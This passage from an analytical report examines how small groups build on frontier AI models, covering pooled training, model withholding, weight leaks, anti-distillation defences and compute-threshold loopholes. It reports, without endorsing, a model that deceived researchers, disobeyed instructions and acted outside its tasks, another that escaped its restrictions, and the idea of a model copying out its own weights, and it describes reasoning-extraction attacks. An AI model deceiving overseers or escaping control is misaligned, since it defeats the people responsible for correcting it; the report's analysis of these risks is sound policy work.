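Better methods shorten the time a group needs to reach any fixed level, as the table of catch-up times shows, and so do cheaper chips. Rahman cites an estimate that the computation a dollar buys grows 1.37-fold a year. If methods improve threefold a year, including this growth cuts the time to match Grok 4 alone from 6.0 years to 4.6. If they improve sixfold a year, the time falls from 3.7 years to 3.1. But chip rents rose during 2026, so a group that rents hasn't been getting this benefit. The leaders also gain from cheaper chips, and some, such as Google, design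 their own.

Groups could also pool their hardware. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, distinguish two arrangements that people often confuse. In distributed training, one organisation trains a model across several distant data centres, as OpenAI did with GPT-4.5. In decentralised training, many independent contributors provide the chips and no central organisation is in charge.

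Both rely on methods that reduce how much the chips communicate. Normally the chips exchange updates almost constantly over very fast connections. With these newer methods, each site trains its own copy of the model on its own data for a while, and then the sites combine their changes. This can reduce communication by up to 500-fold, which makes ordinary internet connections fast enough. The sites that trained one such model, INTELLECT-1, combined their changes only once every 38 minutes.

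Volunteers have pooled a lot of hardware before. The protein-research project Folding@home had about 280,000 graphics chips at its peak, although training a language model is a very different kind of work. Start-ups such as Prime Intellect and Nous Research have trained language models with about 10 billion parameters using chips on different continents. These models scored worse than others of their size, but the companies mainly wanted to show that such training was possible.

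In a study published in May 2026, Rahman, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, simulated much larger runs to examine whether a well-funded developer could train a large model across many small sites. The study gives useful estimates of the efficiency lost by spreading out the work, though it isn't about small groups. Rahman assumed ordinary internet speeds, up to two years of training, enough good text to avoid repetition, and sites that all finish their share of the work on time.

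Under these assumptions, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP costs about three times as much as it would in one place. At threefold yearly progress, that sets a group back by a year. The penalty grows quickly with the size of the run. The hardware costs about $1.6 million for 10²⁴ FLOP, $31 million for 10²⁵ and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. In the largest case, the model would be only about as good as one trained efficiently in a single place with a fifth of the compute.

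The upper figures are much less reliable than the lower ones. Rahman based the efficiency estimates on experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies of the model, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest real run of this kind that the study found, Covenant-72B, used 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the compute that $1 million buys at $3 an hour. The resulting model matched Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. Pooling has so far provided about as much compute as one well-funded small group could have bought on its own.

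Pooling is still useful to people who own chips that would otherwise sit idle, because they don't have to pay for a cluster. But it doesn't reduce the compute a model needs, and Kryś and colleagues expect large companies to adopt any improvement in these methods quickly. The same researchers think the methods suit later stages of training particularly well, since separate machines can make reinforcement-learning attempts without communicating much. The early evidence is mixed even there. INTELLECT-2, which its developers trained this way, seems to do worse than the model it started from, though the cause may have been the reinforcement learning rather than the pooling. If that can be fixed, pooled hardware is more likely to help small groups improve published models than to let them train competitive ones from scratch.

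## When withholding a model would stop others from building on it

A small group that can't train a frontier model needs a larger developer to sell or publish one. A developer can therefore try to stop others from building on its model by withholding it. How long this works depends mostly on what other developers do. In the cases since 2019, it has worked for anywhere from a few weeks to about two years.

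### Degrees of withholding

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts releases into six levels, from fully closed to fully open. At the fully closed level, people outside the company may not know the model exists. The next four levels are staged release, use through a website, use through an API, and weights that people can download. At the fully open level, the training data and code are public too.

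Four arrangements short of publishing a model's weights matter to a group that wants to build on it. The table shows how each one affects the ways the group can reuse the model.

| Arrangement | Training on the model's outputs | Adapting its weights | Building on paid access |
|---|---|---|---|
| No outside use | Closed | Closed | Closed |
| Use by selected partners | Closed, unless a partner passes outputs on | Closed, unless a partner has the file and passes it on | Closed to everyone else |
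| A weakened public version | Open, except for the abilities held back | Closed | Open, with the same exception |
| Paid access without weights | Open in practice, though the terms may forbid it | Closed, apart from any fine-tuning the developer sells | Open |

A weakened version of a model may have the same weights as the full one, with a filter in front that refuses certain requests or sends them to an older model. A student model trained on the outputs can still learn from the full model's answers to every request the filter lets through.

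A developer can also keep a model to itself while publishing much of what others need to make their own. Solaiman separates the model from the material that helps people replicate it, such as a technical paper, training code, settings and training records. Outsiders can sometimes work out some of these details just by using the model. For example, they used EleutherAI's testing software to work out the unpublished sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's API.

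### The conditions, and how long the delay lasts

Suppose a developer reaches a new level of ability and lets nobody outside use the model. A small group that wants the same ability still has several ways to get it. It can adapt a model that is already public, wait for another developer to sell or publish something comparable, use the withheld weights if they get out, or train a model itself. Any one of these is enough, so withholding works only while all of them fail. That gives five conditions:

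1. Models already public aren't good enough for the group's purpose, even after adaptation.
2. No other developer sells or releases a comparable model.
3. Nobody steals or leaks the weights.
4. The methods don't spread through papers, departing staff or rediscovery.
5. Training alone takes the group longer than the delay the developer wants.

Knowing the methods helps other developers catch up and makes it possible for a group to train a model alone, but it doesn't give the group a model to run.

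The group gets the ability as soon as one route delivers it, so the delay is the shortest of the times they take:

delay = min(T_public, T_other, T_leak, T_alone)

Each T runs from the day the developer finishes the model. T_public is the time it takes to adapt existing public models, and is unlimited if they can never do the job. T_other is the time until another developer has matched the model and decided to let outsiders use it. Training alone requires both the methods and the money, so the later of the two sets the pace:

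T_alone = max(T_methods, T_money) + length of the training run

The formula gives the delay compared with releasing the model on the day it was finished. If the developer would have needed two months to prepare a release anyway, withholding the model delays others by two months less than this figure.

The numbers in this example are invented. Developer A finishes a model and keeps it private. Developer B sells access to its models, and developer C publishes its models' weights. A small group has $1 million.

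| Route | Invented time until it delivers the ability |
|---|---|
| Adapting models already public | Never |
| Paying for a comparable model from B | 5 months |
| Downloading a comparable model from C | 11 months |
| Using A's weights after a leak | 30 months |
| Training alone (methods known after 12 months, affordable after 45, run takes 3) | 48 months |

The delay is 5 months. Perfect security at A would not lengthen it, because B would sell its model long before A's leaked. If B also withheld its model, the delay would rise to 11 months, and if C did too, to 30. Better security would lengthen the delay only if both B and C withheld their models. If A kept its methods secret for an extra year, the group training alone would be no slower, because it would still be waiting for the cost to fall. But secrecy might slow B, and if B needed 7 months instead of 5, the delay would also be 7 months.

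The delay also depends on what the group wants to do. A group that wants to remove a model's refusals, or to use the model where no company can watch, needs the weights. Access to B's model doesn't help such a group, so the delay is 11 months.

In practice, developers don't know in advance when a rival will release a comparable model, and this uncertainty means that withholding a model is likely to delay others for less time when there are many rivals. Suppose each rival has a 10% chance of releasing one in any month. With one rival, the average wait is ten months. With three acting independently, the chance of at least one release in a given month is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%, and the average wait is less than four months. The delay therefore depends as much on the number of developers near the frontier as on how fast any one of them is.

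### GPT-2, which two students rebuilt

OpenAI announced its language model GPT-2 in February 2019 but published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. In its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI explained that it worried about misuse of the larger versions and wanted to study the smaller ones first. It published the 355-million-parameter version in May and the 774-million-parameter version in August. The full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, followed on 5 November, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019).

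By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had published a full-size model, partly because others held back too. Hugging Face kept its large version private, and so did a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington, which had built a similar model called Grover.

Then two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model and published its weights before OpenAI released its own model of that size. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided. They adapted Grover's code and hardly changed its settings. The team collected web pages itself because OpenAI hadn't fully explained how it cleaned its training text, and attempts to ask its researchers had failed. On most test sets,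 the team's model predicted text about as well as GPT-2.

The students' replication of GPT-2 is direct evidence about a truly small group. OpenAI had described its methods, Grover's code was available, and the compute was cheap, so training a copy took less than the nine months of the staged release. Withholding the full model therefore delayed others by between six and nine months. The delay would hardly have been longer without the students, since OpenAI acknowledged in November that other developers had released larger language models since August.

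The 774-million-parameter version, public from August, was also nearly as good as the full model at generating believable false news, one of the uses OpenAI feared. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from each version, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10, the 774-million-parameter version 6.72, and the 355-million-parameter version 6.07. OpenAI gave the small difference between the top two scores as a reason for publishing the full model.

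OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse during the nine months. The delay may have worked, but people had three of the four versions and don't seem to have misused those much either. A simpler explanation is that GPT-2 wasn't yet useful enough to make misuse worthwhile.

### GPT-3, which took about two years to match openly

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020. On 11 June it announced an API, at first open only to approved customers, and kept the weights private. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons: sales would pay for research, most smaller organisations couldn't run such a large model themselves, and the company could cut off people who misused it. OpenAI reviewed each customer's application before launch and could change its rules as it learned how people used the model.

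A small group could use GPT-3 if OpenAI approved, and could have it trained on the group's own examples, but could not download the model. Rethink Priorities estimates that generating 150 million words cost $4,000 through the API, and later $240 in compute using BLOOM's public weights. But running BLOOM also required about three months' work by a very good computer science graduate, so the API was cheaper for a single job.

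DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, within seven months of the GPT-3 paper, but this didn't help small groups because DeepMind let nobody else use it. Rethink Priorities counts nine GPT-3-like models developed before May 2022, none with widely accessible weights. T_other is often much longer than the time a rival needs to catch up, because the rival also has to decide to share its model.

Meta announced OPT-175B in May 2022, about 23 months after GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller et al., 2022) reports that the team largely copied its model design and settings from the GPT-3 paper. Even so, the run took 992 A100 chips. Over two months, hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and made the team replace more than 100 machines. Training also became unstable several times, and the engineers had to resume from an earlier saved copy with smaller corrections. Meta let anyone download the versions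 with up to 66 billion parameters, but researchers had to apply for the largest.

When Zhang and colleagues tested OPT without giving it worked examples, it roughly matched GPT-3 on ten tasks and did worse on three. It did even worse in practice, so two years is probably an underestimate of how long it took to match GPT-3.

The methods were public for nearly all of this time. The price of compute and the decisions of the few companies that could pay it kept small groups out. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, roughly 240 times as much as the students' copy of GPT-2. The gap is far larger for today's frontier models. A small group would need years to match those models alone, but can often match them after some months by using other people's open weights.

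OpenAI could have delayed rivals longer by saying less about GPT-3. Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up the spread of similar models, ahead of donated compute and free software. Google and DeepMind already had the chips and engineers, but mainly lacked the knowledge that such models were so useful and that making them larger would reliably improve them. Rethink Priorities estimates that if OpenAI hadn't published its papers, another developer would have discovered this after six months (90% confidence interval: 1 to 18 months). OpenAI did delay the GPT-3 paper by about four months, and DeepMind delayed its Gopher paper by about nine. A developer that announces a powerful model but refuses to release it loses some of its lead, because rivals then know that such a model is possible.

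### Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only selected partners use it. According to Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the model was general-purpose, but Anthropic claimed it was so good at finding software flaws that the industry needed time to prepare. The vendor blog WaveSpeed lists Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the partners. It also quotes Anthropic as having no plans to make this model generally available but hoping eventually to offer others of its class.

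Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reports that roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws and that the company was adding about 150 organisations. A small group outside the programme couldn't use the model or train on its outputs. The programme gave the partners a head start on repairing their software, so its value doesn't depend only on how long everyone else had to wait.

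A comparable general model soon followed. On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Claude Fable 5 on sale and offered Claude Mythos 5 to trusted partners, according to the personal site mythos.one. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to the older Claude Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 had some of those safeguards lifted. Fable 5.1 came out on 1 September. mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic describes Fable 5.1 as the same model as the restricted Mythos 5.1 with different safeguards, and that it costs $50 per million output tokens. At that price a billion tokens would cost $50,000, so a well-funded small group could afford to train a student model on them if the terms allowed it.

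If American officials are right that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Fable 5's outputs, some of the capabilities that Anthropic had kept from the public until June were in weights that anyone could download by mid-July. But Moonshot published K3 just over five weeks after Fable 5 went on sale, which left very little time to train a large model on those outputs. The outputs also probably taught K3 little about attacking software, because Fable 5 was supposed to pass such requests to a weaker model.

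AlgeriaTech's *A Model Too Capable to Ship Openly* reports that Anthropic's own team expected competing laboratories to need 6 to 18 months to match Mythos in this ability. The account is second-hand, and the estimate looks far too optimistic. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also made one of the largest advances in the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tests that April, so another developer came close within weeks, even though Anthropic's restrictions were still in place.

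Once a flaw is found, someone also has to write a fix, and users have to install it. A delay of a few months helps only users who get and install the fix in that time, especially now that an open model, GLM-5.3, can turn Firefox fixes into attacks.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra to the public in September 2026 with its strongest cyber abilities restricted. A small group could still pay for the model and build software around it for almost any other purpose. OpenAI did not intend the restriction to limit the spread of general ability, and it had little such effect.

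OpenAI went further with its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, and dropped plans to launch it in October, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). The company had expected the model to be much better at working without human help, but in internal tests it disobeyed instructions, tried to deceive researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the New York Times. Saachi Jain, who works on safety systems at OpenAI, said the model had got worse in two respects and wasn't ready, according to *【ＡＩ】OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (etnet, 2026).

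OpenAI withheld this model because of how it behaved, not to stop outsiders from building on it, but small groups still couldn't buy access to it, train on its outputs or adapt its weights. OpenAI kept selling GPT-6 Astra and a cheaper model from the newer generation, GPT-6.1 Sol, so customers lost only whatever advantage the withheld model had over those two.

OpenAI ended the gap itself on 17 November, when it released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol and priced Astra's API 20% below GPT-6 Astra's (the-geek.ru, *OpenAI выпустила GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra therefore made customers wait 17 to 47 days longer, if it would otherwise have come out in October and if GPT-6.2 Astra is at least as capable. The newer model's name suggests that it is, but doesn't prove it.

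### When the weights get out

A leak can make all the other routes irrelevant. In 2022 Stability AI planned to release its image generator Stable Diffusion in stages, first as a hosted service and later as weights. Solaiman reports that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted version appeared. Since the company was going to publish them anyway, the leak mainly left it less time to prepare.

Solaiman also warns that developers can't rely on limiting downloads to approved people, because researchers share files with their peers and the developer can't see it happen. Letting partners use a model on the developer's own servers is much safer, although they can still share their passwords or the model's output.

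The risk grows with the number of companies that hold comparable weights. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that each company has a 1% chance a month of losing control of its weights. Over a year, the chance is 11% for one company. With five companies, the chance that at least one loses control of its weights is 45%, if the losses are independent. Each company may therefore think its own security is adequate even though outsiders are quite likely to get weights from one of them.

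Small groups would benefit only if a model's weights leaked to the public or a thief published or sold them. A government or company that stole a model might keep it secret for the same reasons the original developer did. A small group that got the weights could run them without much difficulty, because it can rent enough chips for even a very large model.

Keeping a model off the market reduces the number of people and machines that handle it, but the developer's staff and software still use it, so copies exist on many internal servers. A model that nobody can buy may also be more tempting to steal. The GPT-3 cases don't show whether withholding a model makes leaks or theft more or less likely overall, because Rethink Priorities left out leaks and espionage, which didn't seem to have contributed to the spread of those models.

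Seger and colleagues also raised the possibility in 2023, which they called more speculative, that a model might copy out its own weights. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 after another model had escaped its restrictions, etnet reports. Such an escape lets a model act outside its test environment. It doesn't by itself give anyone else the weights, but it makes the idea that a model could copy them out harder to dismiss than it was in 2023.

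### Whether restraint just moves customers elsewhere

If a rival sells a comparable model, the developer that withholds its own loses money and the public gets the ability anyway. The rival may also be less careful. OpenAI defended its API in 2020 partly by arguing that sales paid for its safety work. Lost sales could therefore make a cautious developer less able to influence how others behave.

The 2026 cases partly support this. GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview within weeks, and Anthropic itself was selling a weakened version of its next model after two months. But customers can't switch to a rival's model until it exists, and they can keep buying the developer's older models while they wait. A short delay therefore loses the developer few sales, and Glasswing's partners used the delay to find flaws.

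When one developer withholds a model, others may also withhold theirs. Hugging Face and the Grover team held back their larger models after OpenAI did, and DeepMind withheld Gopher. In the earlier example with three rivals, the average wait would rise from less than four months to ten if two of them agreed to hold back. Such an agreement fails if one capable developer refuses to join, so it is easier to arrange while only a few companies are near the frontier.

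Developers that publish weights are the hardest part of this problem. The essay *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” …* criticises well-known forecasts for ignoring open models. It argues that a slowdown by the leading laboratories could make some dangers worse, because open models would keep improving while people waited longer for the leaders to build AI that could defend them. This is a good objection to stopping development, but a weaker one to withholding a finished model, because its owner can still use it for defence, as Anthropic's partners did.

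### What the owner gains

A company that withholds a model can still use it to write code, run experiments and help develop the next model, while its competitors can't buy access or train on its outputs. The company gives up revenue from customers, but it can use the chips that would have served them for research.

The best score on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index has been rising by about 14 points a year. If every leading developer kept its best models private for six months, the models on sale would be about 7 points behind the ones used inside the companies. One estimate is that each point makes research about 9% more productive, so the companies' researchers would get about 80% more done than people using the public models. The 9% estimate is probably too high, but even a much smaller advantage would add to the one these companies already have in compute.

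So withholding can keep a particular ability from a small group and also leave the group further behind the frontier. *It Is Untenable* and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, disagree about whether the second effect makes the first more or less valuable. *AI 2027* describes an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. In a reply to the essay, Kokotajlo argues that a year's lag would make open models irrelevant in such a period. He says the leaders' far more capable systems would probably find a terrorist group that was using an older model to make a biological weapon, or limit the damage if they didn't.

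The essay's objection is that an AI dangerous enough to frighten its developers in 2028 would still be dangerous when the public got a similar one in 2029. Kokotajlo says he isn't confident and that his argument depends on how quickly AI improves. The essay's argument is stronger where attack is much easier than defence, or where the leaders' systems aren't protecting the public. Kokotajlo's holds only if the leaders are far ahead and use their advantage well. If he is right, the value of the delay depends on what the leaders do with it, and people outside have to trust them.

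### Power and outside scrutiny

That is a lot of trust to ask for. Solaiman notes that when a few rich companies control the strongest models, they also gain influence over the field's direction, and outsiders can contribute only to work that serves those companies' interests. Withholding a model also lets these companies choose who benefits. Anthropic, for example, decided which organisations could repair their software first. Many were very large, though one of them, the Linux Foundation, does work that also benefits people who had no say in the choice.

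Withholding a model also hinders research. Zhang and colleagues published OPT partly because restricted access had made it harder to study how language models work and to deal with problems such as bias. People trying to prevent misuse may also need the model. Gokaslan and colleagues argued that large language models were the best tools for recognising text that such models had written. OpenAI agreed in part. It released the full GPT-2 partly to help people detect its outputs, and found that training a detector on a larger model's text made it more accurate, but the release also made it easier to evade detection.

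A developer can reduce these drawbacks by giving some outsiders access to a withheld model. OpenAI let four research organisations study the full GPT-2 before it published the model, and wrote a standard agreement for sharing models in this way. But such programmes tend to be small. In 2020, tens of thousands of people applied for academic access to GPT-3, and OpenAI began by accepting what it called a very limited number of them.

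GPT-6.1 Astra is a harder case. The faults that made OpenAI cancel it are the kind independent researchers would most want to examine, and the public knows about them only from OpenAI and from press reports about the company's internal tests. OpenAI could have let researchers study the model on its own servers under tight restrictions, which would have been a better way to let them check than selling it to everyone. This would have kept the model from small groups as effectively as cancelling it did.

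## Limits on reuse while a model is still on sale

A developer that sells access to a model can still make the model harder to copy. Most of the recent effort has gone into protecting written-out reasoning, because models trained on it learned so much more than models trained on ordinary chat answers. Developers also check who their customers are, limit how much they can use, and forbid them to train rival models on the outputs. These measures also burden honest customers, often small groups.

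### Hiding the reasoning

Some developers, including Anthropic according to Tom's Hardware, show customers only a summary of a model's reasoning. They also have to stop people from getting the hidden text indirectly. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* describes Anthropic's recent measures to prevent this. API accounts opened since 31 August can't alter certain earlier parts of a conversation with Claude Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. Older Claude models, which have weaker protections, can't read the newer models' reasoning. With Sonnet 5.5, only the organisation that made a request can use the resulting reasoning. Two classifiers, programs trained to recognise extraction attempts, screen requests.

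In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that these methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99%. The figure covers only the reasoning tokens they extracted, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*, and not ordinary answers. It therefore doesn't show that copying fell by as much, and nobody has measured how much worse the resulting student models are. Anthropic took the measurements on its own platform, without an independent audit, and can only count extraction that it detects. Distillers may also have moved to other providers. Anthropic admits that it doesn't know how long the defences will hold against new techniques, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

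Even if the figures are right, the difference between 90% and 99% matters a lot. Epoch AI estimated that MiniMax may have got 100 billion tokens from Claude. If all of that had been reasoning, a 90% cut would have left 10 billion tokens, more than twice what it takes to distil DeepSeek-R1. A 99% cut would have left 1 billion, well short of what distilling R1 takes but still far more than the number of tokens in the thousand examples used to train s1.

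OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reports an internal test of automated attacks that tried to recover the reasoning a model had produced for an earlier prompt. On average, 54.0% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% succeeded against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones. This is a large improvement, but because the test was internal, it doesn't show how much text real customers were extracting before or since. The low rate is also reassuring only if the developer notices people who keep trying, since about one attempt in 500 still succeeds.

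A student model can still learn from the rest of another model's output when the reasoning is hidden. OpenAI warns that a model trained on many harmless coding answers may pick up skills that are also useful for attacking software. The defences also can't undo earlier copying. Anthropic says Z.ai tried to distil Claude while developing GLM-5.3. If Z.ai succeeded, whatever it gained is now in public weights.

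Anthropic says its classifiers wrongly flag fewer than 0.1% of requests. This hardly affects someone who asks a few questions a day, but an agent may make hundreds of requests during one job. If the error rate were exactly 0.1% and errors were independent, a job of 1,000 requests would have a 63% chance of at least one wrongful block. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some blocked requests, even when the model produced no answer. This makes repeated attempts expensive for distillers, but customers whose requests are wrongly blocked can also be charged.

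Researchers lose more from these limits than ordinary customers do. A researcher testing whether a model's reasoning determines its answer may need to read the reasoning in full, change a step and see whether the answer changes. This is harder when the provider shows only a summary of the reasoning and doesn't allow edits to earlier parts of the conversation. Some developers also had to rewrite software that relied on such edits.

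A small group that wants reasoning to train on can still run an open model such as R1 and keep all of its output, though that model will be several months behind the frontier. Hidden reasoning therefore mostly prevents the group from training on the reasoning of the newest models, and is a much smaller obstacle if the group only wants to improve a modest model.

### Checking customers and limiting volume

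The September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI recommends that American developers watch for usage that doesn't fit the account, such as a new account that immediately uses its full allowance or a subscription with the traffic of a large company. Developers can then cap usage, ask for proof of identity or close the account. Anthropic says it has banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after a campaign began.

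These checks work best against large campaigns. Anthropic attributed 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, whereas the s1 team sent about 59,000 questions to its teacher model and kept 1,000 of the answers. A limit low enough to stop a project like s1 would also stop many ordinary businesses. The checks are therefore good evidence that developers can make large-scale copying harder, but weak evidence that they can stop a small group from collecting enough examples for a narrow task.

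The same group may have more trouble opening an account. In February, Anthropic tightened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, because these were the routes most often used to set up fraudulent accounts. Many honest small groups get access through the same routes. A university team without a company registration or an established payment record may have to wait, while a large business can sign up as usual.

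Developers also give up revenue when they enforce these limits. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, and at $15 per million tokens, each trillion would be worth $15 million. A rival that accepted those customers would gain the revenue and make the limits less effective, so their success depends partly on other companies taking similar steps.

Anthropic shares technical warning signs with other AI laboratories, cloud providers and the authorities. Several companies that share what they see can recognise a campaign where one alone might notice only a few odd accounts. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that cloud platforms and services that resell many models take part. But if one developer wrongly suspects a customer, others that receive the warning could turn that customer away too.

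Leading developers use their terms of service to forbid customers from training competing models on the outputs of the developers' models. A company that breaks the terms can lose its account or be sued for breach of contract. But an academic who trains a small model on a few thousand answers may not know whether that model counts as competing. The terms also bind only those who accept them. Developers can't rely on copyright against anyone else in the United States, where text that a machine wrote without human authorship isn't protected.

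Conversation logs are the clearest example of this limit. Tom's Hardware reports that other developers can buy records of customers' conversations from some services built on American models. The conversations come from ordinary users, so checking accounts for suspicious behaviour doesn't help much. The American developer can forbid such sales and cut off a service that it catches, but it can't recover text that has already been sold. Hiding the model's reasoning still helps, because the logs can't contain text that the service never received.

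### Outputs that are harder to learn from

Another approach leaves the output visible but makes it worse training material. In 2025 Yash Savani, Asher Trockman and colleagues developed a method called antidistillation sampling. Before the teacher writes each token, their program estimates how much training on that token would harm a student, using a smaller model as a stand-in. It then shifts the teacher's choice towards the more harmful tokens:

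adjusted score = log p(token) + λ × estimated harm to a student

Here p is the teacher's ordinary probability for the token, and λ sets the strength of the defence. The program turns the adjusted scores back into probabilities and picks a token.

Suppose two words would continue a sentence equally well, and the teacher gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. If the second word has an estimated harm of 1, the first has none, and λ is 1, the second word's probability rises to 64%. One such change makes no difference to a reader, but many of them over a long piece of reasoning can harm a student trained on it, while the teacher still reaches the right answer.

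In tests on mathematics problems, students trained on the altered text did much worse than students trained on normal text from a teacher of the same accuracy. A stronger setting also made the teacher somewhat less accurate. The results are promising, but the experiments used small open models and don't show how the idea would work on a frontier model with millions of customers. They are more directly relevant to small groups, whose student models are about the size of those tested.

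The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend a targeted version, in which developers subtly alter their models' responses to suspected distillers. This spares most customers, but it is harder on those suspected by mistake. They would notice a refusal and could complain, but they may never find out that their answers are slightly worse. The altered answers would also spoil the results of a researcher comparing models.

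### What governments have done

The American government has mostly left these defences to the companies. The White House issued a memorandum on distillation in April, and the September advisory made non-binding recommendations. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the government had not put Chinese developers of open models on the Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, or issued a comprehensive policy on distillation. It describes a looser mixture of technical defences by companies, bans on government purchases of Chinese models, and support for American open models.

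Tom's Hardware mentioned some efforts in September to sanction companies that distil without permission, but said nothing official had come of them. By early December the measures closest to becoming law concerned chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the Match Act to the annual defence bill, which still had to pass. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says the updated Overwatch Act would permanently ban both the sale of the most advanced chips to China and remote access to them. On 16 November the Commerce Department had already issued an interim rule on Chinese developers renting restricted chips in overseas data centres.

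Chip controls can't stop distillation, because it takes too little compute, but they can limit the training of large base models. Many of the best open models come from China, so if the controls limit training there, small groups everywhere may have weaker models to start from.

China has promised "countermeasures" if the United States uses the accusations as a pretext to contain Chinese developers, but has not said what they would be. The response that would hurt small groups most is for Chinese companies to stop publishing weights, though there is no sign so far that the government plans to require this.

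Whether new restrictions are worthwhile depends on how much distillation contributes to Chinese progress. The policy researcher Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee in April that there was strong evidence that Chinese companies were distilling American models, but that distillation was far from the only factor in their progress. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) argues that policymakers should find out how much distillation adds to the threat before they lock in new rules. That is sensible, since the public evidence consists mostly of counts of exchanges. In the meantime, the American companies' own defences are easier to justify because the companies can reverse them.

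### How a strong model can stay below a threshold

Governments also regulate AI developers according to the compute they use, but when one model builds on another, it may be unclear whose compute counts. Pistillo and Villalobos argue in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) that reuse can produce a strong model that stays below the legal compute threshold. They examined the law as of the end of 2024, when an American executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and the EU's AI Act had a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

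The executive order didn't make clear whether compute used for fine-tuning should be added to the compute used for the original training. A developer could train a model with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP and later give it another 4 × 10²⁵ of general training, so that the total exceeds the order's 10²⁶ threshold but neither stage does. Pistillo and Villalobos didn't want to count every small adaptation, because Hugging Face already listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama. They proposed counting fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the original training compute. They based this on data on how a model's loss falls with compute, which imply that 14.4% more compute improves the loss by about 2%, the smallest change they could confidently distinguish from chance.

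The 15% line would catch a large retraining presented as fine-tuning, but it is a poor test of whether a model has gained a new ability. The 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 closed most of the gap to R1 on competition mathematics after training that used about 0.02% of its base model's compute. Pistillo and Villalobos themselves cite work in which using 0.1% to 1% of the original compute improved performance drastically.

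Distillation creates a different gap, because the student's developer doesn't repeat the teacher's training. By one estimate, distillation and similar techniques can cut the compute needed by up to about tenfold. A company could train a teacher above the compute threshold, keep it off the market, and sell only a student that falls below the threshold. Regulators would notice only if they checked models that developers use internally.

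The tenfold figure is probably too high for distillation at equal ability. Several of the paper's examples show students ten times smaller than their teachers, but those students aren't necessarily as good. In the experiment it plots, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. The paper acknowledges that the experiments behind such estimates weren't designed to measure this.

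The third gap is that developers can enlarge an existing model and train the new parts. Pistillo and Villalobos report that this takes between 20% and 76% less compute than training the larger model from scratch. An enlarged model could therefore match one above the threshold even though its own training compute stayed below it. If the saving is about half, they suggest halving the threshold for such models, to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the United States and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU.

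Their remedies for distillation would cover much smaller projects. One would regulate every student model whose teacher is above the threshold, and the other would lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10²⁴ FLOP in the EU. The base model of s1 took about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so if that compute counts, academics could face duties meant for the largest companies after a $20 training run. They expect the burden to be small because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 10²⁴ FLOP. But distillation lets people who have never trained such a model build on one, and they note that six people developed Orca, one of their examples.

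### The rules on modified models

Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new model, with legal duties of their own, if the modification uses more than a third of the original's training compute. If the modifier can't know or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model counts as a systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. The Commission calls this criterion indicative, so it isn't an absolute rule.

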